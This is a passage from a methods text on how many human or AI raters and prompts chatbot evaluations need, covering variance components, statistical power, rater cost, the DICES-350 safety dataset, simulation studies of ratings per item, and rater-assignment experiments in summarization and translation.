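Thirty raters give a less precise comparison than five here because they all rate the same 20 prompts. The mp and session effects contribute 0.18 ÷ 20 = 0.009 to the error variance, more than everything else combined. Ten raters and 60 prompts make the best full grid of 600 ratings for these variance components because prompts and raters contribute equally, at 0.003 each.

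A study with 60 raters, each with their own prompts, can detect a much smaller difference with the same number of ratings. It covers 60 people's preferences and 600 prompts, so neither source of error stays large. In the last row, each model has a separate panel, so differences in raters' leniency no longer cancel out. The smallest detectable difference rises from 0.16 to 0.28, even though the study has twice as many raters. If the team split the original 60 people between the models and gave each person 20 prompts, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.37.

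The arrangement matters even more to a team that wants to detect a gap of 0.2. If each rater judges both models on ten prompts, the team needs about 37 raters, or 370 ratings per model. The smallest full grid that can detect the same gap has about 24 raters and 153 prompts, or nearly 3,700 ratings per model. Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes four times as many raters in the first arrangement, because halving the standard error requires four times the data.

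#### Floors set by raters and prompts

Adding prompts can't compensate for having only five raters. As the number of prompts grows, every term in the formula shrinks towards zero except the mr term, which stays at 0.03 ÷ 5, so the smallest detectable difference never falls below 0.31. The team can recruit more raters or limit its claim to what those five people prefer. Similarly, with only twenty prompts, the smallest detectable difference never falls below 0.38, however many raters judge the replies.

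Anand measured such a floor for AI judges. With a single judge drawn from a pool of nine, the generalizability coefficient on MT-Bench could not exceed about 0.60, however many prompts were used. Reaching 0.80 with 30 prompts would take 25 judges. The pool included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Without these three, the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.80 and five judges were enough. The floor therefore depends on which raters the evaluators would accept, and this applies to human raters too.

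Anand also compared the smallest differences that the study's four sets of prompts could detect with 60 improvements from published papers. With one judge, those differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median published improvement was 0.28. These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, at which a study detects a true difference of that size only half the time. At 2.8 standard errors, they would be about 0.59 to 1.77.

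#### Extra sessions

A team that has only 20 prompts can still collect more sessions. If each model generates a new reply to each prompt for each of the 30 raters in the table, the session component is divided by 600 instead of 20, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.41 to 0.30. Live chats already work this way because every rater has their own conversation.

Fresh replies help much less with five raters and 120 prompts, lowering the figure only from 0.36 to 0.34. When both are available, new prompts are better than new sessions on old prompts, because adding prompts averages out mp as well as the session effect.

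Asking the same raters to score the same replies again would help even less, because it reduces only the error caused by their slips and passing moods. In Kishore's simulated data, the coefficient for one AI rater with one set of instructions was 0.74. Five repeated scores from that rater raised it to 0.78, while one score from each of three AI raters raised it to 0.87.

#### Very small panels

The factor of 2.8 assumes that the team knows its standard error. In practice, the team must estimate it from the same data. With five raters, it must judge how much preferences vary from only five of them, so a sound test sets a higher threshold for significance.

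*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) handles this with the Satterthwaite approximation, which combines the uncertainty of several variance estimates into one number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the error. Five raters and 120 prompts give only about six degrees of freedom. The smallest detectable difference then rises from 0.36 to about 0.43, and the floor for five raters rises from 0.31 to about 0.41. With 60 raters, the smallest detectable difference is still 0.16 after rounding.

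### Why a high coefficient can miss an improvement

The five-rater study can reliably detect only gaps of 0.36 or more between models, even though its generalizability coefficient of 0.83 is above the 0.80 that many researchers treat as good enough. The model component of 0.04 means that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2. If those averages follow a normal distribution, two models picked at random differ by 0.23 on average, and only one pair in five differs by 0.36 or more.

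The coefficient is high because the study usually ranks the models correctly. In a random pair of models, the one with the higher average would truly be better about 86% of the time, but the gap would be statistically significant in only 42% of pairs. The study would need a coefficient of about 0.92 to detect an average-sized gap 80% of the time.

A team can also raise the coefficient by including a terrible chatbot, because that increases the true differences between models. This would not make the comparison between the two models the team cares about any more precise.

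Something similar happened in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), a large study in which 47 people judged how closely ten real chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers. Differences between the chatbots accounted for 41% of the variance, far more than in the invented example. But much of that came from Claude and Gemini, which scored about 30 points higher than the rest on a 100-point scale. The other eight scored within 2.9 points of one another, with no significant differences among them.

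That result is partly due to the test, which treated the eight chatbots' scores as if each chatbot had answered different questions and so counted variation in difficulty as error. The chatbots tended to do badly on the same questions, with correlations of at least 0.85 between their scores, so a question-by-question comparison would have canceled most of this error. The published figures suggest that such a comparison would have a standard error of about one point or less, so the largest of these gaps might well have been significant for this panel. Aledhari and colleagues did not estimate an mr component, so it is unknown whether other raters would see the same gaps.

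The coefficient can also be low in a very precise study. Suppose a team compares minor updates of one model, so that σ²m is only 0.001, and uses 60 raters with ten prompts each. The relative error variance is still 0.00155, but the coefficient falls from 0.96 to 0.39. If the team measures a gap of 0.02 between two updates, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.13. The team can rule out an improvement of 0.2, which is useful despite the low coefficient.

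Brennan makes the same point about school tests in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, where error can be small even though a coefficient is low if the test takers hardly differ. Brennan therefore suggests reporting both the error and the coefficient, and always including the variance components. For a comparison of two chatbots, the standard error of the difference between them is more useful than the coefficient.

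### Decision studies of tests, essays and speech

Brennan also reports a D study of the Californian science test, in which pupils' results varied widely from task to task. The generalizability coefficient was 0.73 with five tasks and three raters, and 0.82 with ten tasks and one rater, although the second design needed only ten ratings per pupil instead of 15. The published components imply that even unlimited raters would raise the five-task coefficient only to 0.75.

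Raters mattered little because the component for raters favoring particular pupils was zero. Brennan thinks thorough training and a well-defined scoring guide made the raters this consistent. Chatbot evaluators can aim for the same consistency when they ask whether an answer is correct, but they can't expect it when they ask people which chatbot they would rather talk to. People's tastes differ, and training them to agree would remove the preferences the question is meant to measure.

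In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, raters and prompts contributed about equally to reliability. Thirty learners of Chinese wrote stories and replies to emails. With two human raters and two prompts of each kind, the reliability coefficient was 0.81. A single rater would need four prompts of each kind to reach 0.80, which is the same eight ratings per student. A third rater would add little. These projections rest on only two human raters, so the estimated variance from raters favoring particular students is very uncertain.

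As in the science test, agreement between raters on a single task overstates reliability. Two human raters' scores for one email task would correlate at 0.85, but one rater's score on that task has a reliability of only 0.54 as a measure of email writing in general.

Hirschi and Kang's *How many raters should be enough* applies D studies to second-language speech. It concludes that ratings of how easy a speaker is to understand need about 15 trained raters or 50 untrained crowdworkers to reach a coefficient of 0.90. The paper's own variance components don't support the figure of 50, which would otherwise be useful for chatbot studies because they often use crowdworkers.

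For the crowdworkers, the variance components were 3.21 for speakers, 0.98 for raters and 3.70 for the residual. With 11 raters, the generalizability coefficient is 3.21 ÷ (3.21 + 3.70 ÷ 11), or just over 0.90. The dependability coefficient reaches 0.90 with 14 raters. By the same calculation, the two trained panels need 10 to 13 raters for generalizability and 16 to 18 for dependability. These data therefore provide no evidence that a study needs more raters when the raters are untrained.

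The panels heard different speakers, so these results don't show that training is useless either. The crowdworkers' 24 recordings covered a wide range of ability and included four native speakers, which made the speakers easier to tell apart. The effect is even clearer for accent, where differences between speakers accounted for 58% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings and 11% in the trained raters'. By the standard formula, a dependability of 0.90 for accent would take about 73 trained raters, compared with seven crowdworkers. A panel size from one study is a poor guide to another unless the things being rated differ by similar amounts.

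The number of raters needed also depends on whether the scores must distinguish individual conversations or whole chatbots. The shares of variance that Müller and colleagues report for their film conversations imply that the mean of five ratings had a reliability of about 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Reaching 0.80 would take about ten raters per transcript for satisfaction and 30 for humanness. A team might need that many to find its chatbot's worst conversations. Comparing two chatbots does not require a reliable score for each transcript, and the team would usually gain more by spreading the same number of ratings over more conversations.

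### Power when raters and prompts both vary

Clark's warning about samples of words also matters when a team plans a study. Judd and colleagues provide formulas for statistical power, the probability of detecting a true difference, in psychology experiments that sample both participants and stimuli, such as words or faces, from larger populations. Their formula for a fully crossed design agrees with the one above if raters are treated as participants, prompts as stimuli and models as conditions, and session effects are counted as part of mp.

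When the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. Many researchers seem unaware of this. In research on how people judge deception, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

Adding prompts also can't fully make up for having too few raters. In the invented example, five raters with unlimited prompts would detect a true gap of 0.2 only 45% of the time by the normal approximation, and about 29% of the time with a test that accounts for the small number of raters. Sixty raters with ten prompts each would detect it about 95% of the time.

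Judd and colleagues offer several rules of thumb. One is that if a study has 300 raters and ten prompts, or the reverse, adding ten to the smaller number usually helps far more than adding ten to the larger, provided raters and prompts vary to a similar extent. Another is to have each rater judge both models where possible.

Their least intuitive result is that a study has more statistical power when each participant gets different stimuli than when everyone gets the same ones, as long as each person responds to the same number under both conditions. With 30 people and 15 responses each, a shared set contains 15 stimuli, while separate sets contain 450 in total. A later section covers experiments on ways of assigning raters.

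Writing hundreds of prompts may be impractical, so Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into groups that each share a set. In the chatbot example, a study in which 60 raters all judge the same ten prompts can detect a difference as small as 0.55. With six groups of ten raters, each group judging its own ten prompts, the study can detect a difference as small as 0.26. Each rater still judges ten prompts, and the team writes 60 prompts instead of the 600 needed to give every rater a different set.

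Judd and colleagues also provide an online power calculator, but its inputs need converting. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their participant-by-condition and stimulus-by-condition components are half the size of σ²mr and σ²mp here.

### Balancing the cost of raters and prompts

The designs in the table use equal numbers of ratings, but they don't cost the same. Suppose a team pays $20 to recruit and brief each rater, $1 to write a prompt and generate both replies, and $1 each time someone judges a pair of replies. A study in which ten raters all judge the same 60 prompts costs $860, and the smallest difference it can detect is 0.33. For $850, the team could hire 17 raters and give each of them 15 prompts of their own. It would collect fewer than half as many ratings but could detect a difference as small as 0.26.

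When raters have their own prompts, the best number of prompts per rater for a given budget is:

√[(cost of recruiting a rater ÷ cost of one more prompt and judgment) × (σ²mp + σ²s + σ²e) ÷ σ²mr]

With these prices, the cost ratio is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 and the variance ratio is 0.63 ÷ 0.03 = 21. The best number of prompts per rater is the square root of their product, 210, or about 14.5. If a crowdworker costs only $2 to recruit, the best number falls to about five, so the team should hire many people for short tasks. If the raters are doctors who cost $200 each to recruit, it rises to about 46. Both figures assume that people rate as carefully at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is doubtful for 46 long conversations.

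With AI raters, every extra prompt, version of the instructions or repeated score requires only another call to a model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a team can therefore trade all of them against one another within a single budget. In the paper's applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of AI judge, and repeated scores mattered much less.

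It recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from before choosing a design. For a comparison of two chatbots, the pilot needs plenty of raters to estimate σ²mr usefully, even if each judges only a few prompts. An error in this estimate also affects a small panel more than a large one. If σ²mr turned out to be 0.06 instead of 0.03, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.36 to 0.47 for five raters and 120 prompts, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 for 60 raters with ten prompts each.

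## Resampling conversations that many people have rated

The formulas in the previous section predict how well a panel of a different size would do. Researchers can check this more directly with a dataset that has very many raters, by repeatedly drawing small panels from it at random and measuring how much the results vary between panels.

DICES-350 is one of the few chatbot datasets suited to resampling. In it, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). The conversations were at most five turns long, and the people chatting had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Any "yes" made a rater's overall rating "unsafe", and if there was no "yes", any "unsure"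 made it "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters' overall ratings were about 60% "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Such fully crossed datasets are rare because they take so much of each rater's time. The median judgment took two minutes, so a typical rater would have needed nearly 12 hours for all 350 conversations. Most projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, often from different people. With DICES-350, researchers can pick any five raters and use the same five people's ratings for every conversation, which preserves differences in how strict the raters are.

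A single conversation can show how much the verdicts of small panels vary. In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), a person says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. If we draw five of these raters at random, at least three will call it unsafe about 66% of the time. If we draw 25, a majority will call it unsafe about 84% of the time.

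Raters disagreed about many of the other conversations too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.241 for all 123 raters. If we treat this as the reliability of a single rating, the average of five ratings would have a reliability of about 0.61, the average of ten about 0.76, and the average of all 123 about 0.98. These figures describe how well the averages separate safer conversations from less safe ones.

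Even a very reliable average rating may differ from expert judgment. Google's trust and safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of cases. In most of these, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe. Recruiting more raters from the same population would bring a panel closer to that population's opinion, but probably no closer to the experts'.

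### How much raters' backgrounds mattered

Aroyo and colleagues tried to recruit equal numbers of people from 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. In the lynching example, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters chose unsafe. At those rates, a panel split evenly between Black and White raters would average 53% unsafe, and one with nine White raters for every Black rater would average 39%. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. The groups are also small, so the 95% interval for the gap between them is wide, from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

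Homan and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects statistical model to about 101,000 ratings by 252 people. The ratings came from DICES-350 and a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States. Differences between raters and between conversations together accounted for 59% of the variance on the underlying scale. Race or gender alone had no clear effect, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were less than half those of White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. The model had no term for country, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they lived. Age also had a clear effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer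 unsafe ones.

A group can also differ from others in how much its members agree. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divided the agreement within each group of DICES-350 raters by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. They then shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times to see how often chance alone would produce a ratio as extreme.

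No age or gender group stood out, and among the racial and ethnic groups only Latine raters did, with a ratio of 1.14. Combining race and gender produced larger differences. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another. Each of these two groups had only nine members. Of all the ratios for DICES-350, only the one for White men was still significant after correction for the number of tests.

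Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that teams recruiting raters for this task should prioritize race and gender over age. The age effect in the larger analysis suggests the opposite, but the two studies measured different things. A generation can be stricter on average even if its members disagree about which conversations are unsafe.

Other analyses suggest that group differences in DICES are modest. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* compares five datasets and finds the weakest link between demographics and ratings in DICES-350. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for conversations on which raters split into opposing camps. Using only the DICES ratings for unfair bias, they found no such split in most conversations. Across four datasets, however, gender and race consistently helped explain the splits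 that did occur, and about 20 raters per item were enough to detect this reliably. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers each DICES rater's rules for what counts as unsafe. It finds that groups have different priorities and that a majority vote would suppress some views.

A team's response to this should depend on whom the panel represents. If the claim is about American users in general, the raters are a random facet and the panel should resemble that population. The DICES panel does not, because its designers wanted groups of equal size, and only 24% of the 104 raters are White. An analyst could weight each group by its share of the population, but the 25 White raters would then carry more than half the weight, and the average would be less precise than one might expect from 104 people.

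If the claim is about named groups, such as "both Black and White users find the new model safer", the groups are a fixed facet and the people within them are random. Each group needs its own panel. In the invented example from the previous section, 60 raters with ten prompts each could detect a difference between two models as small as 0.16. If the 60 came from ten groups of six, the smallest detectable difference within any one group would be about 0.49. A diverse panel of 60 makes the overall result less dependent on one group's tastes, but it is far too small to support a separate claim about each of the ten groups.

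When everyone rates both models, a panel's mix of groups matters only if the groups prefer different models. DICES-350 can't show whether they do, because all its conversations are with one chatbot.

### Simulating more items or more ratings per item

Teams with a fixed budget must choose how many items to use (N) and how many ratings to collect for each (K). A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one rating each or 50 items with 20 each. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google simulated this choice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026).

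Their simulations compare two automatic systems that label content, for example as safe or unsafe. The better system is the one whose labels are closer to people's. The two studies follow nearly the same steps:

1. Draw N imaginary items. Each has its own spread of human opinion, modeled on a real dataset. For one conversation, 60% of people might say safe, 10% unsure and 30% unsafe.
2. Draw K human ratings of each item from its spread. These serve as the answer key.
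3. Draw K labels per item for system A from the same spread, so that A imitates human opinion perfectly.
4. Alter the spread slightly and draw K labels per item for system B, which is therefore worse.
5. Use a metric, such as accuracy, to measure how much closer A's labels are to the answer key than B's.
6. Repeat this many times. Then do the same with A's and B's labels mixed at random, so that neither system is better, and count how often chance alone produces a lead as large as A's. This proportion is the p-value, and the design is sufficient if it is below 0.05.

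The simulators know in advance that A is better, so any design that fails to detect the difference is too small.

Homan and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets of numerical ratings, including toxic comments, product reviews and hate speech. To make B worse, they shifted its average score on each item up or down by a random amount. For many common metrics, five to ten ratings per item were too few. Mean absolute error, one of the main metrics, is how far a system's average score for an item is from the human average. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference with this metric took at least 25 ratings per item. For a given budget, up to 100 ratings per item often worked better than fewer ratings of more items.

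The number of ratings needed also depended heavily on how different the systems were. For the toxic comments, detecting the difference with mean absolute error took 500 ratings when the largest shift was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1, and 10,000 when it was 0.05. Each halving of the shift multiplied the number of ratings needed by four or five, much as the formulas in the previous section predict. For a dataset of tweets about Brexit, no number of ratings in the published results was enough to detect the smallest shifts.

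*Forest vs Tree* extends the method to categorical ratings, and its five datasets include DICES-350. In this version, B's spread of opinion is a mixture of human opinion and random noise. Suppose people split 60% safe, 10% unsure and 30% unsafe on a conversation, and the noise happens to be 20%, 10% and 70%. If the mixture is 30% noise, as in the main results, B's spread becomes 48% safe, 10% unsure and 42% unsafe.

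The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect this amount of noise on DICES-350, and the best number of ratings per conversation at that budget. The last column is the budget divided by the number of ratings per conversation.

| Metric | Ratings needed | Ratings per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the system's most common label matches the human one | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
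| Total variation: distance between the two full spreads of labels | 500 | 80 | About 6 |
| Wins: the number of conversations on which A's spread is closer than B's | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| KL divergence: another measure of distance between the spreads | 1,000 | 300 | About 3 |

The example above can explain why more conversations help when the metric is accuracy. With a single rating from each source, A's label would match the human one 46% of the time and B's 42%, a small gap that becomes detectable over many conversations. With thousands of ratings of the same conversation, "safe" would be the most common label for the humans, A and B. Both systems would then count as correct, although B's spread of labels is wrong. More ratings per conversation also mean fewer conversations for the same budget, so accuracy varies more from one study to the next.

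Total variation, by contrast, works better with many ratings per conversation. With one rating, the estimated human spread is 100% for a single label, which is far from the true 60%, 10% and 30%. With 80 ratings, the estimate is much better, and A's spread will usually be closer to it than B's.

The designs with only three or six conversations deserve some skepticism. The simulation adds noise to B on every conversation, so a few conversations may be enough to reveal the problem. But a real system might do well on most topics and badly on medical advice, and six conversations could easily include no medical advice. Pandita and colleagues did not test other kinds of noise, which they consider an important gap. They also did not check the simulated results against new ratings, which would have cost too much to collect.

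Across the five real datasets, at least one metric always detected the difference between A and B with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest budgets that worked nearly always used more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that teams often need more than ten. They recommend spending on more items if only the majority label matters, and on more raters if the full range of opinion matters. They also warn that a larger budget may not fix a study with the wrong balance of items and raters. The figure of 1,000 depends on choosing a suitable metric and on B being noticeably worse than A, so a team comparing two very similar systems would need more ratings.

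### Keeping track of each rater

Both simulations treat the ratings of different items as unrelated, as if nobody rated more than one. In real studies, the same people rate many items, and someone who is strict about one conversation is likely to be strict about others. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), tests how much this matters. It draws from the actual ratings in each dataset instead of from fitted distributions.

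Researchers drew samples from DICES-350 in two ways. In the untracked version, they picked conversations at random and drew a new set of raters for each one. In the tracked version, they drew one set of raters and used their ratings of every selected conversation. In both versions, system A consisted of ratings from another random draw of human raters, and system B consisted of ratings from a similar draw, with some changed at random.

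When they changed 30% of B's ratings, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings to detect the difference, for example from 40 people rating 125 conversations. The p-value was 0.019 without tracking and 0.045 with it, so the tracked result was only just significant. The required budget stayed the same partly because Pandita and colleagues tested budgets in large steps, with nothing between 2,500 and 5,000. When they changed only 20% of B's ratings, tracking made more difference to the budget:

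| Metric | 30% changed, untracked | 30% changed, tracked | 20% changed, untracked | 20% changed, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | Not detected |
| F1 score (penalizes missed labels and false ones) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

"Not detected" means that even 50,000 ratings were too few. As with the floors in the previous section, adding conversations can't make up for having too few people.

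The effect of tracking might be smaller if the same people rated both chatbots. In this simulation, A's and B's labels come from separate draws of people, so differences in strictness between the two panels don't cancel out.

Pandita and colleagues also used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. The comments were in batches of 20, and the same small group of raters judged every comment in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for the F1 score and mean absolute error.

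These budgets are smaller than those for DICES-350, but this doesn't mean that toxicity needs fewer ratings than chatbot safety, because the toxicity data have only about five ratings per comment. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 to five raters and repeated the simulation, the p-values followed much the same pattern as those for toxicity. Drawing 40 raters from a pool of five mostly repeats the same opinions, so it understates how much a new panel could differ. A team that has piloted a study with five raters therefore can't use resampling to learn how 40 different people would vary.

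The best number of ratings per conversation also depends on the simulation's setup. For accuracy on DICES-350 with 30% noise, *Forest vs Tree* recommends 1,000 conversations with one rating each. In the follow-up, the simulation required 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation, even without tracking raters. The two papers added noise differently, and only the first assumed a particular distribution of opinion. Both describe DICES-350 as having 123 raters, so they apparently kept the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues considered unreliable. That may have raised the number of ratings needed, though a team hiring crowdworkers could well have some careless raters too.

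### Why "ten raters" does not carry over directly

All of these simulations measure how well a system's labels match people's labels. They apply most directly to choosing between two safety filters, or between two AI judges meant to imitate human raters. Studies in which people rate chatbots usually compare average ratings, without a set of correct labels to match.

In the simulations, more ratings of an item make its answer key more accurate, which matters if a system has to reproduce the spread of opinion on that item. But a team comparing two chatbots' averages doesn't need an accurate score for every conversation, and in the next section's experiments, repeat ratings added little to such comparisons. In the invented example, too, the most precise arrangement of 600 ratings per model had only one rating per reply.

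The advice to use more than ten raters per item concerns how many people rate each conversation, not the size of the whole panel. A study can have hundreds of raters even if each conversation gets only one rating. If the same eleven people rated every conversation, the study would follow the advice, but its result would depend on those eleven people's preferences.

The simulation method could be adapted to chatbot comparisons. Homan and colleagues (2026) suggest dropping the answer key, simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive, and using a metric that compares those ratings directly. They do not report results from this version. To base the simulation on real data and track individual raters, researchers would need a dataset in which many people each rated conversations with at least two chatbots. DICES-350 has enough raters, but its conversations all involve the same chatbot.

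### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters add less information if they tend to make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = raters / [1 + (raters − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models on language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model made an error when its answer differed from the majority of 100 human answers. On one dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Across three datasets, the figure ranged from 2.2 to 2.5. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Human panels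 were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this estimate used ten answers per question instead of nine. Kohli drew the human answers from pooled results, treating people as interchangeable, so the estimate can't reflect whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of people with similar backgrounds might be worth fewer votes. These numbers can't be applied directly to people's preferences between chatbots, because the calculation requires a correct answer to define an error.

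## Experiments on how raters are assigned to outputs

The best direct tests of how to assign raters come from research on summaries and translations. In both fields, researchers had several people judge the same outputs, then used those ratings to compare ways of assigning raters. The results apply fairly directly to chatbot evaluations in which raters read single replies to fixed prompts, because several systems summarize or translate the same document, much as several chatbots answer the same prompt.

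These experiments apply less well to whole conversations. Two chatbots that receive the same opening message may be discussing different things a few turns later, so giving them the same prompt removes less of the variation. In a live evaluation, only one person takes part in each conversation, so any second rating has to come from someone who reads the transcript.

### False positives from ignoring raters

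In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) first surveyed 105 papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented new summarization systems. Of these, 58 compared systems using human raters, in a total of 95 studies. Most papers gave only the number of documents and the number of ratings per summary, which doesn't show how many people took part. If 100 summaries have three ratings each, there could be anywhere from three to 300 raters. Of the 95 studies, 58 did not report the total number of raters, and 25 used five or fewer. Only 26 fully described how raters were assigned, and in nearly all of those a few people judged everything. Pandita and colleagues point out that many public datasets omit the identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person.

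About half of the studies reported no significance test. Among the rest, the most common tests were the t-test and analysis of variance, which assume that every judgment, or every pair of judgments, is independent.

Steen and Markert collected ratings of summaries of 100 news articles to find out how much this matters. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic summarizers and one reference summary. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three crowdworkers judged all 25 summaries in each block. Nobody judged more than one block, so the study had 60 raters and 1,500 judgments for each of two qualities, coherence and repetitiveness. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 in one version of the study and ranked them in another.

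Individual raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 for the coherence scores. But when Steen and Markert split the judgments into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, the summarizers' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. The averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, and results for more similar systems would have been less consistent. Ranking summaries was slightly more reliable than scoring them when raters judged coherence, but slightly less reliable when they judged repetitiveness. Most summaries repeated nothing, so raters who had to rank them may have chosen arbitrarily.

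Steen and Markert then fitted an ordinal mixed-effects model to the scores, allowing raters to differ in strictness and in which summarizer they preferred. Steen and Markert set the true differences between summarizers to zero and simulated new studies, so any significant difference was a false positive. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, but the number of raters varied from three to 300.

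With three raters, the usual tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, when the rate should have been 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when 300 people each judged a single article and the analysis averaged the three ratings for each article.

The false positives come mainly from the mr effect, because the tests count three people's preferences as 100 pieces of evidence. Chatbot evaluations can have the same problem as summary evaluations. With the invented variance components used earlier, three raters and 100 prompts would give a false-positive rate of about 33%.

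Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. One is a mixed-effects model with terms for raters and their preferences. The other is to average the scores within each block and test the 20 block averages, which are independent because no rater or article appears in two blocks. The team has to plan the blocks before collecting ratings, because if crowdworkers can judge as many items as they like, their ratings will probably overlap too much to form independent blocks.

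### Giving raters different documents

More raters also made real differences easier to detect. In further simulations with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people did all the rating.

Steen and Markert next compared two ways of using the same number of judgments. In the crossed version, three raters judged the same articles, while in the nested version each rater had different articles. In both versions, raters judged all five summaries of each article they received, so a rater's leniency could not give one summarizer an advantage over the others. The nested version had more statistical power at every study size they tested, with the largest advantage in small studies.

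They also drew smaller samples from the real ratings and compared the results with those of the full study. Nested samples matched the full study at least as well as crossed samples, and usually better. This check somewhat favors nested samples, because they include more of the 100 articles on which the full study's scores are based. The simulations avoid this bias because they generate new articles each time.

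The invented components suggest how large these gains might be for chatbots. Each design in the table has 300 ratings per model, and every rater judges both models.

| Raters | Assignment | Prompts | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone judges the same prompts | 100 | 0.46 |
| 60 | Groups of three share five prompts | 100 | 0.24 |
| 60 | Each rater has five prompts of their own | 300 | 0.20 |

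Most of the improvement comes from having 60 raters instead of three, so sharing prompts costs much less precision than using a smaller panel.

### Repeating a ranking of translation systems

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked which study designs give the same ranking of systems when a study is repeated. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the proportion of pairs of studies with the same design in which the second study confirms every significant difference found in the first. For example, if the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, then A must again score better than B, and C better than D, but the new differences need not be significant.

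This standard is strict because 15 systems give 105 possible comparisons, and reversing one significant result counts as failure. Riley and colleagues chose it because ordinary rank correlations mostly reflected pairs of systems that differed so much that almost any study could separate them. About a dozen other measures led to the same conclusions.

Under this measure, however, a study that finds no significant differences always counts as confirmed, because it reports no difference that the next study could contradict. A high stable ranking probability therefore doesn't show that a study is large enough to detect the differences a team cares about.

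The data came from 181 English documents, which 15 systems translated into German and 13 into Chinese. Professional translators marked each error as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three of them rated each translation, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by selecting from these ratings under different rules. The results show how stable rankings are when the same pool of raters receives different work, but not how stable they would be with a new pool.

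#### One rater for all versions of a document

Having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document produced the largest improvement. Compared with unrestricted assignment, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for German and also helped greatly for Chinese. Riley and colleagues also tested a weaker rule, in which each rater judged the same number of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents. This worked much better than unrestricted assignment, but generally worse than having one rater judge all the translations of a document.

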